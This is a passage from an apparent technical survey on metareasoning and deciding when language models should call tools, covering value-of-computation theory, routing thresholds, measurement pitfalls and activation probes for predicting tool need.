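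When an agent has several tools, the value of trying one also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, also with equal chances. The agent can learn the exact worth of either at a cost of 0.2. If it also has a safe option worth 0, it should investigate the first, because it would choose the second even if that were worth only 0.25, so learning the second's worth would not change its choice. If the safe option is worth 1, the agent should investigate the second, because it can take the safe option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. A fixed ranking of tools, from most to least worth calling, can therefore be wrong.

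### Never, always or selectively

The company with 10,000 problems can use the same reasoning to compare whole policies. Never calling the tool gives 1,000 errors, and always calling it gives 200, one for each misstated problem. A selective router that hands over 90% of the problems the model would fail and 10% of the rest would make 900 + 900 = 1,800 calls.

The router keeps 100 problems that the model fails, which produces 100 errors. The number of other errors depends on where the misstatements fall. If they are spread evenly, 2% of the 1,800 handed-over problems go wrong, adding 36 errors for a total of 136. If all 200 fall on problems that the model would fail anyway, the router hands over 90% of those problems, adding 180 errors for a total of 280. In the net values below, each right answer counts as 1 and each call subtracts 0.05.

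| Policy | Calls | Errors if misstatements fall evenly | Errors if all fall on the model's failures | Net value, even case | Net value, other case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Always call | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Selective | 1,800 | 136 | 280 | 9,774 | 9,630 |

In the even case, the selective router misses a tenth of the failures but still makes fewer errors than always calling, because a call can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Always calling repairs 980 wrong answers but spoils 180 right ones, and the selective router avoids most of that spoiling. In the other case, always calling repairs 800 answers and spoils none, so it is more accurate than the router, which misses some failures the tool could have repaired.

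More generally, if x of the 200 misstatements fall on problems the model gets right unaided, the selective router makes 280 − 0.8x errors (assuming it is no better or worse at spotting the misstated ones). It makes fewer errors than always calling the tool only if x is more than 100. The company can't work out x from the router's record of catching failures, so it has to run both routes on the same sample of problems and see where the errors overlap. Some overlap seems likely, since confusing wording makes a problem harder both to solve and to translate.

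The selective router can still be the better choice on cost when it is less accurate. In the less favourable case, it makes 80 more errors than always calling but saves 8,200 calls, which is worthwhile if a call costs more than 80/8,200, or about 1%, of the value of a right answer. At 5%, the selective router is clearly better. The company should call every time if the tool is a calculator that costs almost nothing to run, or if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

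### Deciding how long to think about whether to think

Estimating p takes computation too. A router could spend longer on its estimate, but deciding how much longer might also be worth some computation. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's version of this puzzle. By the usual theory of rational choice, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

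In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or choose a second option, which pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. A calculator might settle whether the number is prime, but the person may not know whether the calculator can handle it. A book of algorithms might help with that, but it isn't obviously worth buying. Each way of resolving a doubt is another option that the person may have doubts about.

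Economists who explain imperfect choices by the effort of thinking often assume that people still choose the best way to think. This seems inconsistent, because choosing how to think should take effort too. Lipman's answer uses an operation F, which takes a set of options and adds every procedure for resolving doubts about them. Starting from the set A of basic actions, F(A) adds ways of choosing an action, F(F(A)) adds ways of choosing among those, and so on. The sequence would end at a *fixed point*, a set O for which F(O) = O, because O would already contain every way of resolving doubts about its members.

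The sequence A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on doesn't generally reach such a set, because at each stage the person can only ask questions about earlier stages, and a procedure that draws on all the stages belongs to none of them. Lipman proves that the sequence always reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough beyond the infinitely many finite stages. The ordinary sequence is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many facts, and the number of steps has a limit. A router with a time limit and a cap on its output roughly meets these conditions.

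At the fixed point, the agent picks whichever option seems best, and there is no further level to consider. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels, which exist only in the theorist's construction. So we can consistently suppose that a limited agent makes the best choice it can see, and the regress doesn't show that routing is impossible. But Lipman's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without constructing one, so it doesn't give a builder a routing rule. The agent may also be badly mistaken about which option is best, and no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

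*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two of the other replies philosophers have tried. One weakens the standards of rationality for limited agents, and the other judges an act by the deliberation that produced it. On the second view, a company that chose its routing rule sensibly did nothing irrational, even if the rule left a problem to the model instead of sending it to the tool and the model got it wrong.

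For a practical router, the possible gain limits how far the regress is worth following. If misstatements are spread evenly, always calling the tool is worth 0.93 of a right answer per problem after costs. Calling it only on the problems the model would fail, if the company knew exactly which those were, would be worth 0.993. Choosing which problems to hand over can therefore gain at most the difference, about 0.063 of a right answer per problem. The selective router in the table gains 0.047, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that.

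Hay and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. On average, an optimal agent performs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each step of thinking about the route costs 0.1% of the value of a right answer, the company's router should take no more than about 63 steps on average. In individual cases, an optimal agent may exceed any fixed limit if the evidence for and against keeps balancing out, though very long runs are extremely unlikely.

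### Why exact metareasoning is hard

Even if the regress stops after one level, finding the best way to allocate thought can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper with five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour would save in each city. The most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it could save 4, but only by dropping that plan and spending all six on the third city.

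Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this allocation problem is NP-complete, because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. A fast method exists if each extra hour adds no more value than the one before. Verified tools often don't meet that condition, because a proof search may produce nothing usable until it finishes.

A router faces a problem like this when its calls share a fixed number of solver hours. If every call takes the same time, it can rank problems by their gain, q − p, and work down the list. If calls take different but known times, choosing the best set is the knapsack problem. However, ranking problems by gain per second and stopping at the first call that doesn't fit loses less than the gain from that one call. With thousands of small calls, the loss is negligible.

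Choosing a sequence of tests is harder still. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot faces a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Identifying a staircase is worth 2, a hole 1 and a canyon 0, and guessing could destroy the robot. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small item and listening for it to land, even though this test can never identify the gap by itself. Starting with the drop test gives an expected value of 5/12, while starting with the building test gives at most 1/3.

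Planning such tests is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Conitzer and Sandholm do not present their results as an argument against metareasoning, and the results concern fixed limits on thinking rather than a cost per computation. If a router knows the cost of each call and handles each problem separately, it needs only the threshold rule, which takes one subtraction and one comparison once the router has its estimates.

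For planning problems more generally, Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, note that deciding how to think about a problem is at least as hard as solving it. *Metareasoning for planning under uncertainty* proves that it need not be much harder, because the extra work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper still runs into the regress of reasoning about how to reason, and uses fast approximations instead.

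### Looking one step ahead

The formula at the start of this section uses the usual approximation, which considers only acting now or performing one more computation and then acting. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a fuller definition, which assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way after the computation and includes the cost of everything it goes on to do. This definition is right in principle, but to calculate the value, the agent has to plan all its later thinking.

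When the one-step rule stops at the wrong time, it stops too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends another computation, an optimal agent would also continue computing. But the rule often stops too early because changing a decision can take several steps. In the robot's case, dropping the item has no one-step value.

A router can reject a useful tool call if it evaluates each step separately. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, and the router deducts 2 points for translating a problem for a solver and 3 for running the solver. Together, the two steps raise the chance of success from 90% to 98%. Translation alone changes no answer, so a router that evaluates it separately will calculate a loss of 2 points and never start. If it evaluates both steps together, it will calculate a gain of 8 points minus the 5 deducted, or 3 points overall. A builder who uses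 the one-step rule should therefore treat formulating the problem, solving it and reading the result as a single computation.

The approximation can work well despite its flaws. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. But when they used the approximation in an Othello program to choose which positions to examine by their estimated value, the program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same method to evaluate positions.

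### Learning when to think

The other practical way to stop the regress is to do the metareasoning in advance. A builder can take weeks to find a good rule, which the router then applies in a moment. Over the 10,000 problems in the even case, the selective router is worth 474 more right answers than always calling the tool, so the company comes out ahead if building and running the router costs less than that.

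People may learn such rules from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2017 model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which a person learns to predict which mental strategy suits which type of problem. The model treats this as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the learner looks at the features of a case, picks one option and finds out only how that option turned out. Similarly, a router in use gets no information about what the other route would have produced.

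Oh and Gobet also describe a later model of the feeling of knowing, the sense that a forgotten name is somewhere in memory. In that model, the feeling helps a person end a hopeless search early and persist with a promising one. Like SATzilla's features, it helps predict success before there is an answer. These models explain how people could allocate effort sensibly, but people can behave as a model predicts without being optimal, so the models support learned routing only indirectly.

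The evidence from language models is more direct. De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write out their reasoning only when it was worth the extra text. The training questions came from four sets covering school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction, with 1,024 from each. For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning, and each chain z received the reward

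log P(right answer | question, z) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × length of z

where P is the model's own probability and γ sets the price of length. The researchers kept the chains with above-average rewards for their question, trained the model on them, and ran this procedure five times.

The baseline was STaR, an established method that trains models on reasoning that led to right answers, whatever its length. The smaller model scored 50.1% with an average of 171 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens for STaR. The larger one scored 63.5% with 146 tokens, compared with 61.9% and 215. The accuracy gains are within the margin of error, but the 23% and 32% reductions in tokens are not. The models also learned to vary the length of their reasoning by question. The smaller one wrote up to 50% less on questions it could answer without reasoning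 than on the others.

This is close to what a router has to learn, but the reward isn't quite right for tool calls, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and the threshold rule depends on their difference. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 1% gives a reward of 2.3 before the length penalty, while raising it from 20% to 80% gives only 1.4, although the second is far more useful. A builder who wants to train a router should use the difference in probability as the reward.

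Newer systems reason explicitly about what to compute while they work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a controller that assigns tasks to other model calls, called workers. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the workers have produced, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the compute and assigns the work. For example, if a proof depends on one unverified lemma, the controller may have a worker check the lemma before trying a new approach. The controller's own calls count against the same budget as the workers'.

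Dahal and colleagues compared this with a simpler agent that had the same workers and budget but chose each action in a single call. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, the controller did better in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to reconstruct a program, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of tests with the controller and 63.7% with the simpler agent. The comparison doesn't show which part of the design helped, and the same number of calls can use different amounts of compute because some calls are longer. The controller relies on instructions, not training, to judge what a step is worth. Its overhead could make results worse when the budget was small, but with larger budgets it kept improving after the simpler agent had levelled off.

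## Measuring which problems need the tool

The threshold rule needs two numbers for each problem: the chance that the unaided answer is right, and the chance that the tool route gives a right answer. To estimate them, a builder has to run the model on problems with known answers and see what happens. Wu and colleagues run every problem three times:

1. *Without the tool.* The model sees only the problem and answers it.
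2. *With the tool forced.* The model has to call the tool but writes the search query or calculation itself. If it doesn't request a call, the software makes one anyway, with the original question as the input.
3. *With the model choosing.* The model sees a description of the tool and decides whether to call it.

Comparing the unaided run with the forced run shows which problems the tool would have helped with. The run in which the model chooses shows how well the model decides when to use the tool.

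### Need and utility

Write s₀(x) for the score of the unaided answer to problem x, and s₁(x) for the score with the tool forced, both between 0 and 1. The model *needs* the tool for x if s₀(x) falls below a bar that the builder sets. Wu and colleagues set the bar at 0.9 for written replies, and for arithmetic they count any wrong answer as need. The *utility* of the tool is the difference

u(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x).

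Since no score exceeds 1, u(x) is at most 1 − s₀(x), the amount by which the unaided answer falls short of a perfect score. An answer that scores 0.85 unaided can gain at most 0.15 from the tool but can lose up to 0.85, and one that scores 1 cannot improve.

A model's need for a tool sets an upper limit on the tool's utility, but doesn't guarantee that the tool helps at all. In one set of 1,000 long multiplications, Llama3.2-3B failed every problem without a calculator, so it needed one every time, but it also failed every problem with one.

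Whether a problem needs the tool also depends on the model. Without a tool, GPT-5.5 got 81% of the same 1,000 multiplications right, GPT-OSS-120B got 11%, and Qwen3-30B-IT got almost none. A builder who labels problems as needing a calculator therefore has to relabel them for the next model.

### Seven models with a search engine

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models on six tasks. Three tasks offered web search: the 500 requests to describe a named thing, 500 questions from real ChatGPT conversations, and 314 short factual questions from a public benchmark. The other three offered a calculator: school word problems altered to use large numbers, products of two to eight numbers, and squares of single long numbers.

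The table gives factual accuracy on the 500 descriptions, with the share of requests searched in brackets.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
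| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Searching every time raised the open models' scores by 0.11 to 0.20 and GPT-5.5's by almost nothing. No model scored higher by choosing when to search than by always searching, although some avoided many searches. Qwen3-30B-A3B came within 0.01 of its always-search score with 56% of the searches. Of Mistral and Llama, one never searched and the other always did.

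GPT-OSS-120B, this time with the search engine Perplexity, made both kinds of routing error. Search improved the reply to 173 of the 500 requests. The model searched on only 79 of those, and it also searched on 65 requests where searching didn't help. The always-search score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 across four search engines, so the choice of engine made little difference.

The models were also poor at keeping to a budget. Wu and colleagues told them the price of each call and gave them $10,000 for the whole set. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent, even when the prompt stated how many calls remained. When the models had to work out how many calls remained themselves, none kept its searching under control. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore enforce it in software.

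### Why a router can't reach the hindsight score

The hindsight policy keeps the better of two finished replies, so the last column partly reflects luck and is not a reliable target for routers. The larger of two scores a and b equals (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.855 over its two runs, so a hindsight score of 0.94 means the scores of the two replies to a request differed by about 0.17 on average.

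Some of that difference is due to the search and some to chance. GPT-5.5 picks its words partly at random, so two unaided replies to the same request would also differ. If they also differed by 0.17, choosing the better one in hindsight would score about 0.94 without the tool. A second unaided run would show how much of the apparent benefit is real.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works this out for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the unaided answer is right with probability p, the tool route is right with probability q, and the two succeed or fail independently. A router that commits to one route can do no better than the larger of p and q. The hindsight policy succeeds unless both routes fail, so its success probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If p and q are both 0.5, no such router can beat 50%, but the hindsight score is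 75%.

In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) measured the effect for a choice among three language models, each of which answered 500 competition mathematics problems 30 times. The best single model was right 96.1% of the time. Knowing in advance which model was most likely to solve each problem would have raised this to 97.4%, and counting a problem as solved if any of the three models was right would have given 98.0%. So about a third of the apparent room for improvement was unavailable to a router that sends each problem to only one model. A benchmark with one answer per model could have produced any figure from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 answers were recorded.

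The hindsight score becomes nearly meaningless with more tries. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports that hindsight selection with ten tries raises the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 94% to 100%. Each question has four options, so ten blind guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe this fault in research on solvers in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*. The usual "perfect selector" takes the best of one run per solver, but many solvers make random choices. They ran 21 such solvers 50 times each on random formulas and found that the usual method had overstated the gap between the single best solver and a perfect selector by about 15%. Selectors like SATzilla were therefore closer to perfect than they had seemed.

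The remedy in that paper is to run each option many times and credit the one with the best average. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) runs each option only twice, which takes less compute, and counts an option only if it is right both times. This is strict, because an option that is right 80% of the time gets credit only 64% of the time.

Even after luck is removed, the ceiling is the score of a router that knows every option's chance of success, while real routers have to estimate those chances from the problem. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods of routing between models on five benchmarks. Many reached similar accuracy, far below the hindsight score, and more training data and larger networks helped only modestly.

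### When calls do harm

The calculator tasks gave a more extreme mix of results. Each cell in this table shows the share of correct answers without the calculator, then the share when its use was forced.

| Model | Word problems | Products of several numbers | Squares of long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.11 → 1.00 |
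| Gemma3-27B | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.66 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

On plain multiplication, the calculator brought GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS and Gemma to a perfect score, and the two Qwen models did nearly as well. On word problems, forcing its use lowered the score of every model except GPT-5.5. For Llama, it corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. The model has to work out which calculation the problem requires, pass it to the calculator and use the result in its reasoning, and it can make a mistake at each step.

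Search can make an answer worse even when the model uses it as intended. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about football instead, scoring 0.58.

GPT-5.5's accuracy on the short factual questions also fell, from 0.65 unaided to 0.57 with search forced, but some of that drop may be measurement error. The answer key lists Warren Buffett as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a post he left at the start of 2026. A model that looked up the current answer would be marked wrong.

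A search engine also gives little warning when it has failed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts search with running code, where a mistake often produces an error message. A search nearly always returns something, and models tend to be more confident just because they have searched.

Researchers can also measure harm call by call within a single run. *ToolGate* (2026) made agents that work with images commit to an answer just before and just after each tool call. The call corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time, replaced a right answer with a wrong one 9.9% of the time, and left the answer unchanged the remaining 78.3% of the time. This method misses calls that help only several steps later, but it avoids comparing two separate runs that might differ by chance.

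### Predicting need and utility

A router has to predict need or utility before either run. Wu and colleagues first tried asking the models questions such as whether they knew the answer or needed help. The replies changed noticeably with the wording, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed none.

Wu and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Each probe received the model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One probe predicted need, using labels from the unaided run. The other predicted whether the tool would improve the score, using labels from both the unaided and forced runs. They tested each probe only on problems it had not been trained on. These tests exclude GPT-5.5 because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its activations.

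For most models, the need probe was more accurate than the model's own report. On the 500 descriptions, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80 for GPT-OSS and the two Qwen models, but only 0.55 for Mistral, barely better than guessing. Using the probe to decide when GPT-OSS should search raised the score from 0.72 to 0.76. This matched the score from always searching with 28% fewer searches, though still far more than the model made on its own.

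The utility probe was weaker, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.69 on the same task. Adding a description of the tool to its input lowered its AUROC for four of the six models. When the probe chose which requests to search on, Gemma and Mistral each scored 0.75. Searching on the same number of randomly picked requests would average about 0.74 for Gemma and 0.76 for Mistral. The probe did better for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.74, compared with an expected average of about 0.70 for random picks.

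Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each probe has to predict. Need depends only on the model and the problem, so the activations can contain all the relevant information. Utility also depends on what the search engine will return and how well the model will use it, and the prompt contains little evidence about either. The utility labels may also make prediction harder, because each is a difference between two scores and includes the random variation of both.

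### What changes when the tool is verified

A verified tool returns correct results, so q, the chance that the tool route succeeds, depends only on how well the model states the problem and uses the result. If q is about the same for every problem, the problems that most need the tool are also those where using it has the greatest utility, so a router doesn't need to estimate utility separately.

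Problems that multiply several numbers come close to this ideal. Qwen3-30B-A3B got 42% of them right unaided and all of them right with the calculator. If it can use the calculator on only 40% of the problems, the best possible score is 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82. The need probe scored exactly that, so practically every call went to a problem the model would have failed. When the model chose its own calls until the budget ran out, it scored 0.66, about what random calls would achieve. But this is an easy test for a probe, because the problems range from two short numbers to eight longer ones, and a rule that counts digits might do as well.

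The model's handling of the tool doesn't become reliable just because the tool is. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school mathematics problems padded with related but irrelevant sentences. They changed one part of the set-up at a time, with these results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

- It solved 90.7% by reasoning unaided.
- It solved 86.8% when it had to write in the format for tool calls but had no tool.
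- It solved 48.8% when it could call a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful.
- It solved 76.6% with a working calculator.
- It solved 82.2% when the calculator's output was replaced by the correct final answer.

GPT-4.1-mini did worse when the tool gave it the answer than when it worked alone. The dummy calculator probably exaggerates the harm of calling a tool, since useless output can itself mislead a model. But the 14-point loss with a working calculator doesn't depend on the comparison with the dummy. The two Qwen3 models in the study did better with the correct answer supplied than they did unaided, so the loss is not inevitable.

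*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) sorts such failures into four kinds: skipping a tool the task requires, ignoring the tool's result, inventing a result, and calling a tool needlessly. In tasks that require a tool, the tool returns values the model would not guess, so an ignored result is easy to spot. The best of 19 models avoided all four failures on 86% of tasks. A builder should therefore measure q with the model that will use the tool, even if the tool has been proved correct.

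### Faults in the measurement

The accuracy of the labels for need and utility depends on the scores they are based on. For written replies, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each reply into separate claims and check them on the web. The score is the share of claims that are correct. A reply with no claims scores 0, so an honest "I don't know" gets the same score as a reply whose claims are all false. Three people reviewed the verdicts on 100 replies and agreed with 92% or more of them, but Wu and colleagues call this a limited check because nearly all the labels were the same.

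Using a model as a judge can badly distort the labels. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, scored the same multiple-choice answers both with a judge and by comparing the chosen letter with the key. On general knowledge questions, the largest of four Google models beat the smallest by 15.9 points under the judge and by 28.9 under the key. On medical questions, the judge overstated the difference by 10 points because it rewarded confident medical prose that ended in the wrong letter. A router trained on the judge's scores would hand over too few of the general questions. Problems suited to a verified tool usually have answers that a program can check, so builders can often avoid a judge.

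A short limit on answer length can make a tool look more necessary than it is. In the tests by Garg and Sagtani, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 65% of the answers to the general knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues allowed 512 tokens. Half of the answers by the two reasoning models that Chen tested ran to about 1,900 tokens or more, so a limit of 512 would have cut off most of the work in those answers. A tight limit also favors using a calculator to multiply long numbers, because the call takes one line while working by hand takes many steps.

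A very high limit can waste computation. Chen set the limit at 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 answers reached it, most of them stuck in repetition. By a rough measure of computation, those 31 answers accounted for up to 60% of one model's total. Garg and Sagtani recommend a limit that cuts off fewer than 5% of answers.

Another fault can arise in the unaided run, because merely offering a model a tool can make it fail questions it could otherwise answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), six models were asked simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They got 98.2% right with no tool on offer and 63.5% with a related tool that they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. Without a tool, it could say what an anemometer was, but with a weather tool on offer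 it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and a one-sentence instruction recovered most of the lost answers.

Testing the model without the tool while the prompt still offers it would therefore overstate how many problems need it. The same effect can make answers worse after deployment, so a separate router should remove the tool's description from the prompt when it leaves a problem to the model.

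The most common mistake is to run each problem only once. Suppose that the unaided model and the tool route are each right 90% of the time on every problem, with independent errors. The tool then makes no difference to accuracy, but if each problem is run once with it and once without, it appears to fix 9% of the answers and break another 9%. Repeated runs reduce this error, and *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* uses ten unaided runs per problem to label whether the model needs a tool.

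The company with 10,000 problems also needs a large enough sample. Its selective router is more accurate than always calling the tool only if the model solves more than half of the misstated problems unaided. A test on 500 problems would produce about ten misstatements. If the model solved seven of those ten problems unaided, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points takes about 96 misstatements, and therefore about 4,800 problems with known answers. The company needs unaided runs only for the 96 or so misstated problems, so it is practical to repeat each of those ten times.

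## Finding a signal that the model will fail unaided

A builder can label old problems by running the model on them, but a router has to decide about each new problem before anyone knows whether the unaided answer would be correct, so it needs a signal that tends to accompany failure. The table compares five candidates. All except agreement among samples are available before the model writes an answer.

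| Signal | How the router gets it | Extra cost per problem | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Ask the model whether it can solve the problem without tools | One short reply | The reply depends on the wording |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | One short reply | Many problems get the same number |
| First-token probability | Read how likely the model is to begin with a tool call | Almost nothing | It reflects the model's habits as well as its need |
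| Agreement among samples | Let the model answer several times and compare the answers | Several full answers | A mistake the model always makes looks like certainty |
| Probe | Run a small classifier on the model's activations | Under a millisecond | It may not work on new kinds of problem |

The easiest signal to try is asking the model whether it needs a tool, but models' answers don't reliably match what they do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* had models reply only "yes" or "no" to whether a problem required a tool. In the worst case, a model's answer differed on nearly half of the samples from the decision it made while solving the problem.

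In principle, a model's stated confidence gives a finer scale. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On trivia, the AUROC of the stated numbers was between 0.50 and 0.64, so some models' numbers predicted correctness no better than chance. The numbers from the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were much more predictive on simple sums, with an AUROC of 0.91.

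Checking whether samples agree has a sound logical basis, because if two answers to a sum differ, at least one is wrong. But five samples take five times the compute of one unaided answer, and if a calculator call takes less than that, the router might as well call the calculator every time. Checking agreement makes more sense when the tool is a proof search that takes an hour.

A router can also monitor the model's activations after it starts on a problem. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, added a network of 5 million parameters that predicts from a model's activations and attention patterns whether its answer will be correct. For models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, its predictions on mathematics and factual questions were more accurate than those of large external judges. This approach still uses compute for the part of the attempt that the router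 monitors.

### When2Tool

The most detailed comparison of these signals for tool calls comes from Sun and colleagues' When2Tool benchmark. It has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own tools, such as a calculator, a calendar or a program that runs code. Fifteen have standalone tasks, and the other three have tasks with three steps, where each step depends on the one before. Six environments cover each of the three kinds of need (computing, knowing and executing). The benchmark has 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks, and a program checks every answer.

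Each environment has three difficulty levels. In the calculator environment, an easy task is 20 + 20, a medium one is (810 × 87) − 85 + 178, and a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions or trillions. Sun and colleagues tested six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

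When models had tools but no advice about using them, most made about one call per task or more, even on easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, Qwen3-4B cut its calls on the 2,250 single-step test tasks from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell by 18.5 points from 89.2%. It lost about 17 right answers for every 100 calls it saved on easy tasks, and about 42 for every 100 it saved on hard ones. The two Llama models, which had started out making far more calls, lost no accuracy when given the same prompt.

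Sun and colleagues then told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call, so these figures are a poor measure of how well they judged whether they needed one. Qwen3-14B did not have this problem. It made 28% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

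Sun and colleagues ran each model without tools on 900 training tasks and labelled those it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations of every layer at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. On the test tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. With only 90 training tasks, it was still above 0.81 for every model.

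The software acts on the probe's estimate by writing the first sentence of the model's reply. If the estimated probability that the model needs a tool is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and may still do the opposite. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tool calls. At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the results varied widely between models.

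| Model | Probe AUROC | AUROC on medium tasks | Accuracy and calls, no steering | Accuracy and calls, steered by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 88.2%, 2,709 | 88.3%, 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 89.2%, 2,118 | 88.5%, 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 93.7%, 2,211 | 92.4%, 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 94.1%, 2,404 | 90.1%, 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 79.5%, 3,708 | 69.7%, 2,381 |
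| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.85 | 83.1%, 4,377 | 88.3%, 2,871 |

The small average loss depends on Llama-3.3-70B, which gained 5.2 points while Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8. The probe probably contributed little to that gain. The larger model mostly did not follow the opening sentence, and its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold. When the researchers forced it to follow the probe by fixing the format of its reply, its accuracy at the same threshold was 56.0%. The result is more convincing for the three smaller Qwen models, which lost at most 1.3 points while making 21% to 45% fewer calls.

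### The signals on the same tasks

An appendix compares the probe with three of the other signals on Qwen3-4B. Each signal controlled the same opening sentence, so only the source of the decision differed. To get a graded score from self-report, Sun and colleagues asked the model whether it could manage without tools and used the probability it gave to "No". The table shows accuracy at three cutoffs for each signal, with calls per task in brackets.

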